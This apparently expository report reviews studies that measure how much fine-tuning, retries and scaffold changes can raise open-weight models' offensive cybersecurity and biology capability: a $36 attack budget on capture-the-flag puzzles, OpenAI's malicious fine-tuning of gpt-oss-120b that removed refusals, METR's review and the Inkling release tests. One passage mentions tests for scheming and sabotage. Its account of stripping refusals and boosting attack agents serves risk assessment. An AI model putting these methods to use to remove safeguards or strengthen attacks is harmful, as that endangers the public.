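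This limit affects revision loops most, because each round adds an earlier solution and comments on it to the prompt. Guidance-TTT gives its adviser short summaries instead. Even with summaries, more information did not always help. Adding the summary of a second earlier solution cut the TriMul kernel's runtime from 1,226 to 1,167 microseconds but lowered the packing score from 91.9 to 82.1.

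## Combining methods within a fixed budget: a worked example from security contests

Anyone with limited computing time has to divide it between training, longer attempts and more attempts. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared five ways an attacker could use 8 H100 GPU-hours, which cost under $36 to rent, to improve an open-weight model at computer security puzzles. They reported a gain of more than 40% over the default score.

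One reason for fixing the budget was that lawmakers had considered similar limits. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have applied the same rules to a model and to versions of it fine-tuned with less than a set amount of compute. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei describes each released model as surrounded by a bubble, and the size of the bubble depends on what an attacker can change. He suggests that the bubble may show what harm a developer could have foreseen better than a single score does, which matters in American negligence law.

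### The puzzles and the starting score

In a capture-the-flag contest, players solve each puzzle by finding a short hidden string of text called the flag. A program can check a submitted flag with certainty, so the agent always has a reliable verifier. Wei and colleagues argue that real attackers often get equally clear feedback, because they can usually tell whether they have got in.

The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter programming model from Alibaba. A public scaffold let it run commands, read the results and submit flags. The puzzles came from InterCode CTF, a set of 100 taken from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. Wei and colleagues dropped ten that the agent had no way to solve. Seven needed servers that no longer ran, two relied on images and one lacked a file. Counting those ten as failures would have reduced every score and every gain by about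 a tenth.

They divided the other 90 puzzles into 54 for development and 36 for testing. To make the two sets equally hard, they first ran the agent ten times on every puzzle, sorted the puzzles into five bands by success rate, and drew puzzles for both sets from each band. An attempt could last up to 20 rounds. In each round, the model sent a message, usually containing a command, and the computer replied. With one attempt per puzzle, the unmodified agent solved an average of 58% of the test set, or about 21 of the 36 puzzles.

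The rules barred help from a stronger model or a human expert, because such help would make it unclear whether the added ability came from the model or the helper. This excluded fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions, a method that produced some of the largest gains in competition mathematics. The results are therefore a lower bound on what $36 could achieve.

### Five ways to spend the budget

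Wei and colleagues tested three methods that use a deployment-time compute budget, for work on the target itself, and two that use an offline budget, for work done before the agent meets its target. Any improvement from offline work carries over to later targets.

In the repeated-attempts method, the agent starts again from scratch after each failure. Eight GPU-hours allowed up to 33 attempts. The average number of unsolved test puzzles fell from 15.1 after one attempt to 11.5 after two, 8.9 after five and 7.0 after ten.

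Allowing more rounds gives the agent longer to finish each attempt. Gains stopped at 40 rounds, partly because the agent tended to get stuck. In one attempt with a limit of 60 rounds, it repeated itself from round 5 until the end. Longer attempts also leave less money for retries. With a limit of 50 rounds, the budget covered only five attempts.

In **prompt refinement**, the same model reads the record of a failed attempt and writes a short note naming one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The program adds the note to the puzzle description before the next attempt. The budget covered up to 15 such attempts.

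**Self-training.** The agent worked through the development puzzles once and solved 33 of them. Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the records of those 33 successful attempts, much like one round of the expert iteration that Greenblatt and colleagues used on password-locked models. Collecting the records took 1.68 GPU-hours, training took 4.30 and testing took 1.12. The remaining budget allowed at most three more attempts at the test set.

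In **workflow refinement**, the model rewrites the part of the scaffold that controls each round, for example to draft several replies and choose one. The program scores each new version on the development puzzles and shows the model the results before it writes another. Each version used about 2.06 GPU-hours and the final test took 1.33, so the budget allowed three versions.

The table gives average results on the 36 test puzzles. The success rates follow from the paper's counts of failed puzzles.

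| Method | Budget used | Attempts per puzzle | Unsolved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent, 20 rounds | none | 1 | 16.2 | 55% |
| 30 rounds | deployment | 1 | 15.1 | 58% |
| Repeated attempts | deployment | 10 | 7.0 | 81% |
| Prompt refinement | deployment | 10 | 6.7 | 81% |
| Self-training, 5 passes over the data | offline | 1 | 16.8 | 53% |
| Workflow refinement, 2 versions | offline | 1 | 13.2 | 63% |

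The paper gives two counts of unsolved puzzles for the unmodified agent with one attempt, 16.2 and 15.1. The lower count matches the 58% baseline. Because the two counts for the same agent differ by about one puzzle, differences of that size in the table mean little.

This matters most for self-training. The paper's main text reports that the model trained for five passes beat the original at every number of attempts, but the paper's failure counts show it solving slightly fewer puzzles than the original on a single attempt. Neither result is strong evidence of a change. Training for ten passes made the model's answers less varied, which lowered its score when it had many attempts, and doubled the number of failures in which it kept repeating one command.

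The evidence for workflow refinement is stronger. The refined agent solved three more puzzles than the unmodified one and eliminated failures caused by badly formatted output, which had averaged 2.9 per run. Searching for longer did not help, since 13.4 puzzles remained unsolved after nine versions. The paper also plots the best average score among the versions tried so far, which can rise through luck alone.

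### Prompt refinement against plain repetition

Wei and colleagues found that prompt refinement was the best use of 8 GPU-hours, even though plain repetition allows about twice as many attempts with the same compute. They argue that refinement searches more efficiently, because an agent that starts from scratch may repeat its earlier mistake, while a note about that mistake can lead it to try something new.

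The explanation is plausible, but the difference between refinement and repetition is small. After ten attempts, refinement left 6.70 puzzles unsolved and repetition left 6.99. The gap was widest after five attempts, at 0.86 puzzles.

The paper's classification of failures does little to support the explanation either. Refinement cut formatting failures from 2.9 to 0.2 per run, and plain repetition cut them from 2.4 to 0.1, so the drop need not come from learning from mistakes. Failures from running out of rounds fell from 7.3 to 3.1 with refinement and from 6.7 to 2.8 with repetition. Refinement did somewhat better on puzzles where the agent kept repeating a command. Those failures fell from 0.9 to 0.6 with refinement and from 0.9 to 0.8 with plain repetition, a difference of only 0.2 puzzles per run.

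### What the 40% measures

The reported 40% improvement is relative to the baseline. It raises the success rate from 58% to 81% (0.58 × 1.40 = 0.81), a gain of 23 percentage points, or from about 21 puzzles solved to 29. Misreading it as a gain of 40 percentage points would give 98%.

The gain also compares different numbers of attempts. The baseline is pass@1, while the improved score allows several attempts. Changing the comparison changes the result:

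- One ordinary attempt against ten refined attempts: from 58% to 81%, a relative gain of 40%.
- Ten ordinary attempts against ten refined attempts: from 80.6% to 81.4%, a relative gain of 1%.
- One ordinary attempt against one attempt with the refined workflow: from 55% to 63%, a relative gain of 15%.

Almost all of the headline gain therefore comes from repeated attempts. The flag checker shows which attempt worked, so the gain is a real overhang if the default evaluation allows only one. But some developers already allow more. Wei and colleagues list earlier tests in which OpenAI allowed 12 attempts for its o3 and o4-mini models and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the 40% gain would disappear against baselines like these, because the default score would already include it.

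The small test set adds uncertainty. If each of 36 puzzles is simply solved or unsolved, the standard error of a 58% score is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 36) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of 16 points either way. Averaging over a dozen attempts per puzzle reduces this somewhat. The paper's own confidence intervals cover only repeated attempts at the same puzzles, not the choice of puzzles.

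The gain is more certain than either score because both scores come from the same puzzles. A rough calculation from the published counts gives the gain from ten plain attempts a standard error of about 4 points, and so a 95% range of roughly 15 to 31 points, or 25% to 55% in relative terms. Retrying clearly helps on puzzles like these, but the test set is far too small to show that refinement works better than repetition.

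### Targets that can be reset

Whether an attacker can retry depends on the target. In a resettable environment, such as a puzzle that consists of a file on the agent's own computer, the agent can return to the starting point after a failure or move on to an identical copy. In a non-resettable environment, earlier actions leave traces that affect later ones, as when a website locks an account after several failed logins. Wei and colleagues call these environments non-stateful and stateful, respectively.

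Repeated attempts and prompt refinement both require resetting the target, so neither works if the agent has only one chance. The remaining options are more rounds, self-training and workflow refinement, and the best single-attempt result in the table is 63%. At a budget of $36, the measured overhang is therefore about 23 points for targets that can be reset and between 5 and 8 points for those that can't, depending on the baseline count. Extra rounds also help less without a reset, because the agent cannot undo a bad step.

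The two offline methods also require practice material. Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker can study a target and build a copy to rehearse on. Their development puzzles came from the same contest as the test puzzles, so the practice material matched the test about as closely as it could.

The ranking also depends on the number of targets. $36 spread over 36 puzzles is $1 per puzzle, and the cost of retrying grows with every puzzle added. An improved workflow costs the same to develop whether the agent uses it on 36 puzzles or 3,600. A budget of 8 GPU-hours for a few dozen targets therefore favours deployment-time methods, while someone with thousands of targets might reasonably put more into preparation.

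The study tested different combinations of rounds and repeated attempts, and allowed a few retries after the offline methods, but it did not look for the best mixture of all five methods. An agent with a refined workflow that also writes notes after each failure might do better than any of the versions tested.

### Harder puzzles and newer models

The large gain comes from high-school puzzles that the model could already solve more than half the time. Wei and colleagues also ran the agent on 200 puzzles from a New York University contest and on the 40 puzzles of Cybench, from four other competitions. With 20 rounds and one attempt, it solved an average of 6.5 of the 200 and 2.6 of the 40. Raising the limit from 10 rounds to 30 added fewer than two solved puzzles on the larger set and about half a puzzle on Cybench. More attempts helped on both sets, but most puzzles stayed unsolved. Wei and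 colleagues did not test prompt refinement, self-training or workflow refinement on these harder puzzles. OpenAI trained its own open-weight model for security work before releasing it and found much smaller gains.

Later studies cover parts of the design. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes gave two unnamed models ten attempts at each of 79 InterCode puzzles. One model solved 49% of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other did so for 57%. Retrying can therefore help on about half of the puzzles, which fits the earlier result.

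Longer attempts barely helped these two models. Extra tokens stopped helping before 1 million per attempt, and one model used its full allowance of 2.5 million on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts but did not benefit from a larger allowance. Prompts that asked for more structured reasoning did not help either. However, Seah and colleagues wrote those prompts in advance, so their result is only weak evidence about whether notes based on a model's own failures would help.

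A stronger open-weight model made better use of long attempts. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on 39 Cybench puzzles, with three attempts at each and a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt. It solved 86.3% on average. When they counted every attempt that cost more than $0.80 as a failure, the score was 76.1%, a difference of 10.3 points (95% interval 4.3 to 17.1, allowing for variation between puzzles). The model refused none of its 117 attempts, so refusals don't explain the gain.

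The method can detect a gain only if the original attempts had money left to spend. DeepSeek v4 Pro showed no improvement above $0.80, but its attempts were limited to $0.75, so the comparison could not have shown one. The benefit also depended on the task. On questions about recorded cyberattacks, which test defensive work, Kassianik and colleagues raised DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20, and its score went from 73.0% to 73.9%. The agent had often already missed the relevant evidence, and more searching did not find it.

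Changing the model raised scores far more than any of these budgets did. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder solved under 7% of Cybench, while DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76% for at most $0.80 per attempt. The two studies used different scaffolds and slightly different versions of the test, but these are unlikely to explain a gap of about 70 points. DeepSeek v4 Flash's score at the $2.10 budget leaves less than 14 points to gain on Cybench, so measuring its overhang properly would take harder puzzles.

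The picoCTF puzzles are public, so a model may have read solutions to some of them in training, which could distort any of these results. Having read them would raise the baseline and could also inflate the gain from retrying, since the model might recall a partly memorized solution on only one attempt in ten. Kassianik and colleagues checked for this on their defensive questions by removing the evidence and all the tools. GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points from the questions alone, while GPT-5.6 Luna earned 13.1%. A similar check for security puzzles would withhold the files and ask the model for the flag.

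## Worst-case tests by developers before release

Wei and colleagues worked on a model that anyone could already download. A developer can run the same kind of experiment before publishing the weights, while it can still keep them private. In worst-case fine-tuning, a developer tries to train its own model to its highest dangerous capability. OpenAI, which calls this malicious fine-tuning, tried it on gpt-oss-120b before releasing that model in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with at least 27,000 times the $36 budget, but reports gains close to zero on security contests.

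### Choosing an adversary, a budget and a comparison

The developer first has to decide what kind of outside group to imitate, because an overhang depends on the group's budget. Wallace and colleagues chose a technically skilled group with good RL software, the means to collect specialised training data, and a computing budget of around seven figures in dollars. Such a group could train gpt-oss-120b much further but could not build a model of that quality from scratch. To imitate it, they used the RL methods OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. These methods are probably better than those available to most outsiders.

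Next, the developer trains the model in the area of concern and tests it before and after. Wallace and colleagues started from a version of gpt-oss-120b saved shortly before release. They used the highest reasoning effort throughout, so a higher score after training can't be due to a change in that setting.

The last step is to compare the results with other models. Three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, represented what an attacker could already download. The difference between their results and those of the trained gpt-oss-120b is an estimate of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to existing models and tools. The researchers also compared the trained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High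 if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. If the trained gpt-oss-120b stayed below o3, it would presumably stay below High as well, as long as the tests measure the abilities that matter.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a developer releasing weights must consider the many variants other people could make from them, and that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst case. It says developers must also test the model's capabilities after adversarial fine-tuning before they release it.

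OpenAI's framework also tracks whether models can speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune for this ability because they thought gpt-oss-120b was too far below the High level for further training to matter.

### Biology: large gains, mostly from two causes

One stage of training removed nearly all of the model's refusals without lowering its general scores. The researchers also used RL to improve how the model searches the web while it reasons, and trained it on biology questions from public and internal collections. In early experiments, the model had been furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers added practice protocols with errors that o3 had inserted.

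Four tests measured the result. Most of their questions are harmless in themselves and stand in for skills that a dangerous project would need.

| Test | Kind of answer | Expert baseline | gpt-oss-120b after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | long, marked against a rubric | about 20% | above the experts, level with the three open-weight models |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | multiple choice | 80% | one point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
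| ProtocolQA | short, naming an error in a protocol | 54% | below the experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | short, on protocols not found online | from 12 scientists with doctorates | below o3, clearly above the three open-weight models |

The 80% baseline on tacit knowledge is the score of a group vote, which takes the experts' most common answer to each question, while the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA is the 80th percentile of individual experts' scores.

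The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After training, it scored above the experts' 20%. By the definition of an overhang, the entire new score counts as a gain, although the model must already have had some of this knowledge. The model rarely refused on the other three tests, so training had to raise those scores in other ways. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and to the model no longer refusing. Even with the extra practice, the model did not reach the expert baseline at finding errors in protocols.

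The trained model scored below o3 on every test except tacit knowledge. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On those, the trained model scored about the same as o3 on average. It also scored 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

These comparisons probably exaggerate how much the release added, because OpenAI gave the three rival open-weight models neither the extra training nor the same tools. The researchers also compared the models as released, with no browsing for gpt-oss-120b. On most of the tests, another open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

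#### Two attempts to go further

Extra computation at answering time did not help. On the tacit knowledge test, majority voting left the score flat no matter how many of the model's answers were counted. When a question depends on an obscure fact that the model hasn't learned, the model may well give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

Wallace and colleagues also examined whether restoring biology text would improve gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had filtered hazardous documents out of the training data and roughly halved several of the biology datasets. The closed model o4-mini had similar general scores but no such halving, so it should have been better at biology if the missing text mattered. It was no better after similar training to end its refusals. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may get no quick gain from training gpt-oss-120b on more biology text.

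This is weak evidence. Halving a large collection may leave most of its facts in place, since the same facts tend to appear in many documents. The comparison with o4-mini also does not show the effect of restoring the hazardous documents, which the researchers list as a possible source of further gains.

### Cybersecurity: hardly any gain

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used RL to train the model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles from high-school contests, college contests and an uncategorised set. The model had a web browser and a terminal with standard security tools. The researchers used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept a set of professional-level puzzles for the final test. To prevent cheating, they blocked websites with published solutions and any page containing the flag, and they saw no cheating.

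Training raised the score on the professional puzzles slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss-120b scored below o3. The published margins are too narrow. The paper labels them 95% intervals, but they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers 90%. Like the margins in the eight-GPU-hour study, they reflect variation between repeated attempts at the same puzzles but not variation from the choice of puzzles. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large improvement than against a moderate one.

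The researchers then tested the models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a long sequence of steps. Four were easy and one was moderately difficult, and a professional could probably complete all of them. Every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints. This is good evidence that the models lacked important skills in mid-2025, but it is a poor measure of an overhang, because a model would still have scored zero if training had raised the share of steps it completed from a tenth to half.

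#### Other methods

Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by an internal predecessor of o3. They repeated this after having gpt-oss-120b rephrase each message in its own words, in case the other model's style was interfering. Neither version helped. They then had the model propose several possible commands at each step and choose the best, which helped only slightly. They reported that none of the additional methods added more than four percentage points.

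Repeated attempts can eventually add more than that, but the number needed is large. To estimate it, the researchers fitted this curve to their results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α describes how much new attempts differ from old ones. Attempts are independent if α is 1, and repeating an attempt adds nothing if α is 0. If p were, for example, 7%, the model would need about 19 attempts to reach 75% with α = 1 and about 365 with α = 0.5. The second figure is close to the 367 attempts that Wallace and colleagues estimated for 75% on the professional puzzles.

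That estimate is an extrapolation, and the researchers call the method naive. The formula treats the whole test as one puzzle and, like Brown and colleagues' curve, approaches 100% however hard some of the puzzles are. The caption to their chart also has a different target, hundreds of attempts to reach 50%. Under the formula, reaching 50% should take at most about 184 attempts, half the number needed for 75%. It is probably safest to read either figure as "hundreds".

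Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced group could make hundreds of attempts when searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines. That many failures on someone else's live system would probably attract attention.

### Why $36 appeared to achieve more

Much of the contrast with the eight-GPU-hour study comes from how the two studies measured gains. The 40% gain in that study is relative and compares one attempt with ten. OpenAI's contest scores are pass@12, so the original gpt-oss-120b already had twelve attempts at each puzzle, and the gain includes only what training added. In a similar comparison, with ten attempts on both sides, Wei and colleagues' best method improves the score by 1%.

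Both studies also found that fine-tuning on security puzzles brought almost no improvement. In their nearest equivalent to OpenAI's experiment, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their agent on its own successful attempts, and its single-attempt score went from 55% to 53%.

The puzzles differed as well. Wei and colleagues used high-school contests, where their agent already succeeded more than half the time. Retrying helps most on puzzles that a model solves occasionally, and RL needs some successes to learn from. Professional contests have fewer puzzles that a model solves occasionally, so they also give RL fewer successes. OpenAI could not report a trained score on the high-school puzzles because it had used them for training, so the trained models from the two studies cannot be compared on a common test.

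Another difference is how much training the developer had already done. gpt-oss-120b had been through extensive RL before release, including on many software engineering tasks, and Wallace and colleagues expected more RL to bring only targeted improvements. In METR's earlier experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI's own training had likewise produced most of the gain on agent tasks, and METR could add little more.

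The security tasks also lacked the two causes of the biology gains. gpt-oss-120b never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Browsing rarely helped. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%.

Wallace and colleagues add that most failures came from the model wasting time on slow commands, misreading tool output, ignoring hints, giving up on promising approaches or guessing an answer too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. They were not surprised that training on 264 puzzles had not fixed habits that much broader training had left in place.

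This last explanation can also support the opposite conclusion, because a better scaffold might correct these mistakes, for example by warning the model about time limits or handling badly formatted output. Wei and colleagues' refined workflow eliminated formatting failures, and METR found that a little work on the scaffold substantially improved o1. OpenAI's scaffold was basic, so the failures show what this agent could not do but are much weaker evidence about what a better agent could do with the same weights.

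Nobody has separated these causes experimentally. One test could be to give gpt-oss-120b the $36 treatment on the high-school puzzles, starting from a single attempt. A large gain would suggest that the measure and the easier puzzles were responsible, while a small gain would suggest that the model's earlier training was.

### What the study may have missed

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why their scores might fall short of the true maximum. Their training data were small and uneven. The data included many cryptography puzzles, for instance, but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They did not try scaffolds that track progress and divide the work among several agents, which had raised scores in earlier research. They also did no further pre-training, which might have supplied knowledge that RL cannot.

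Later work on the same weights shows that the choice of method can greatly affect results. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b while it built on its own earlier solutions. Its best program for a graphics processor ran more than four times as fast as the best one from independent attempts, which are what OpenAI counted in its pass@k estimate. The method needs a graded score, which capture-the-flag puzzles do not give, so the result does not transfer directly to them. But it shows that a near-zero gain on one kind of task is no evidence that the model has little overhang in general.

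OpenAI's threat model also did not cover an adversary who starts from weights that someone else has already retrained. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. A malicious group could start from those weights without needing the start-up's money or expertise.

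#### METR's review

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and could make only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. It read an early draft, a description of the training data and records of a preliminary experiment on o4-mini. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight as implemented and one more as partly addressed. Some changed the experiment. For example, OpenAI added the practice protocols with inserted errors after METR asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA. METR cared about that test because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so it might decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI also corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated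 performance, then retested all the models.

METR had also asked OpenAI to report refusals before and after training and to distinguish them from lack of ability, so the paper includes separate results for a version of the model trained only to stop refusing. These results let readers see how much of the biology gain came from the rest of the training.

OpenAI only partly met one urgent request, which was for clear criteria for the High level. It told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers can therefore check whether the trained model scored below o3, but not how far either model was from those thresholds.

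### How far models have moved since

The comparison with o3 dates from 2025, and o3 is no longer a useful stand-in for the most capable models. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released an open-weight model called Inkling. It scored 41 points on the general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while gpt-oss-120b scored 24, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*. The best Chinese open-weight models scored higher than Inkling.

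Scores on individual tests have risen too. At high reasoning effort and without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 14.9% on Humanity's Last Exam. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports 87.2% and 29.7% for Inkling, and 89.5% and 40.1% for GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

Security skills have advanced too. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tests models on applications with real, publicly known vulnerabilities and on contest puzzles, in stages that run from analysing a flaw to exploiting it. The three open-weight models it tested succeeded on 59% to 64% of the requests it classes as unsafe, more than the closed models did. They led partly because they rarely refuse, so the lead doesn't show that they were more skilled. The tasks also differ from OpenAI's cyber ranges, so the two sets of scores don't show a rise from 0% to 60%. But Wallace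 and colleagues, who found that current models were well below the High level in cybersecurity, tested those models in 2025.

They anticipated this. If progress continued at a similar pace, they wrote, even small open-weight models might reach the High level.

Methods for improving gpt-oss-120b have also advanced since its release, so a developer that relies on a worst-case test would have to repeat it as better methods appear.

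### The Inkling assessment

Thinking Machines Lab is one of the few developers that reported a worst-case fine-tuning study in 2026. It released its Inkling model on 15 July and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. Inkling accepts text, images and sound, and uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of test. The company's own tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cybersecurity and more general misuse. Some measured the models' knowledge of a dangerous subject, and others measured their ability to apply it in a realistic setting. Another set paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The two models performed much like other open-weight models on all of these tests.

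Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling. Scale AI tested it for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how it responds to vulnerable users, including in conversations about self-harm. FAR.AI, whose toolkit separates a model's accuracy from its willingness to answer, tried to bring out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model can detect when it is being tested. Only FAR.AI's task closely resembles measuring an overhang, since the others mostly concern how the model behaves.

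The third kind of test was the fine-tuning study, meant to bring out worst-case capabilities. The model card mentions variants with suppressed refusals, which the company used to estimate what Inkling could do without its safeguards. Suppressing refusals corresponds to the first stage of OpenAI's experiment, before the training in biology and security.

Based on all three kinds of test, Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Neither the Inkling card nor the lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives scores for the variants with suppressed refusals, so readers cannot calculate an overhang or compare it with OpenAI's. The cards' safety scores, such as Inkling's 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, describe the model as released and do not set an upper limit on what a modified Inkling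 could do.

The company's assessment was broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it considered whether Inkling's range of inputs, ease of customisation or accessibility might make an existing harmful capability easier to use. For OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues had judged marginal risk by test scores alone and listed ease of fine-tuning among the factors they left out.

The compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 GB of graphics memory, while that of Inkling-Small needs 180 GB and fits on a single high-end processor. Yet Inkling-Small scores slightly higher on GPQA Diamond, with 89.5%, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, with 80.2% against 77.6%. The second release therefore made about the same capability, as measured by these tests, available to many more people.

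Both companies compared their models mainly with existing open-weight models, a baseline that rises with every release. OpenAI judged in 2025 that gpt-oss-120b added little, and Thinking Machines Lab judged the same of Inkling in 2026, by which time the general index had risen from 24 to 41. Both judgements may be correct, but Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of such releases could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without a clear jump in any single release. They advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

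Thinking Machines Lab changed the release order for its next model, offering fine-tuning before publishing the weights. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (5 November 2026) announced that the model was available through the company's own fine-tuning service. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. Until then, it could still withdraw the model.

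## Reading the result: ability revealed, ability taught, or nothing found

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) of the open model OLMo that each solved 3.5% of a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

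The starting scores did not distinguish the two checkpoints. Scores after training can be just as ambiguous, because a model that lacked an ability may learn it from enough examples and end up level with a model that already had it and needed only a little training to show it. If an attempt to raise the score fails, the model may lack the ability, or the method may have been too weak to bring it out.

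### Measuring what training adds, in bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose telling these cases apart by how much information the model has to absorb. Their measure treats the training data as a message. Two people hold identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only one of them has the answers. She sends the answers one at a time, in a code built from the model's predictions. An answer to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so an answer at 1/4 costs two bits and one at 1/2 costs one. After each answer, both people train their copies on it, and later answers usually become cheaper. The excess description length (EDL) is

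EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the cost of answer i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of answers, and L is the average cost of an answer to a new question once training has finished. The sum in brackets is the length of the whole message. Subtracting n × L removes what the trained model still cannot predict. What remains is the information that training moved into the parameters in a form that helps with new questions. A tester can compute it from the losses on the first pass through the data and one final test.

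Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, which takes two bits per answer, and after 1,000 training questions both need only half a bit. One already had the ability and reaches half a bit after ten questions. The other has to learn it, and the number of bits it needs per answer falls by the same small amount with every question. If the tester repeats the training with different amounts of data, the EDL is as follows.

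| Training questions | Ability revealed: total bits | Bits per question | Ability taught: total bits | Bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 7.6 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.015 | 751 | 0.75 |

These invented numbers follow the pattern that Donoway and colleagues predict. When training reveals an ability, the total number of bits is small relative to the improvement, and the bits per example fall as the dataset grows. When training teaches an ability, the total is large, and the bits per example can rise while the model is still learning.

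One of their toy models explains the rise. In it, a task consists of many separate facts, each example shows one of them at random, and the model can generalise only after it has seen them all. This is the coupon collector's problem from probability theory. With 50 facts, it takes about 225 examples on average to see every one, and 50 of those are spent waiting for the last fact. Early examples therefore barely improve performance on new questions, and the gain per example grows as the model gets closer to having seen every fact.

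Another toy model addresses how a single demonstration can have such a large effect. In it, a task has 1,024 possible rules, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a particular yes-or-no question. If the correct answer is "yes", that one label eliminates the other 1,023 rules and provides ten bits of information. A model that already has the right rule among a few candidates may need just one such example. But labels this informative must be rare. A yes-or-no label can't provide more than one bit on average, although one passage in the paper claims that it can.

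Two practical checks follow from the theory. If the tester shuffles the training answers at random, the EDL should drop to about zero, since memorising random answers doesn't help with new questions. The tester should also score only the answer itself, because a model learns the answer format quickly, and the early burst of bits from the format can obscure how it is learning the subject.

The evidence that real models follow these patterns is still thin. Donoway and colleagues preview experiments on Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters, with arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In one experiment, they first taught a model multiplication in a different notation. A task that had looked like teaching then looked like eliciting and needed 10 to 100 times less information. This is a good test because the researchers controlled what the model already knew, but it doesn't show whether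 the patterns hold for a model the size of gpt-oss-120b. The result also changes with the training settings, so comparisons between models need the same settings. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, while the longest argument about revealing and teaching concerns RL.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

If RL only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, the original model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using Qwen and Llama models on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva questions, an original model with 32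 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

In one run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell. Training made common solutions more common and eliminated some rare ones. Lower variety was only part of the cause, because the 256-attempt score remained below the original model's even when the trained model's temperature was raised until its answers were equally varied.

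To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the original model's working on some of the hardest problems. It had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 school word problems they checked and for five of the six AIME 2024 problems. The original model also gave high probability to solutions written by its trained version, which suggests that it could have produced them, but that analysis covered only two problems.

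Unlike RL, supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised the score at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning can teach new ways of reasoning, whereas current RL stays within what the original model could already do.

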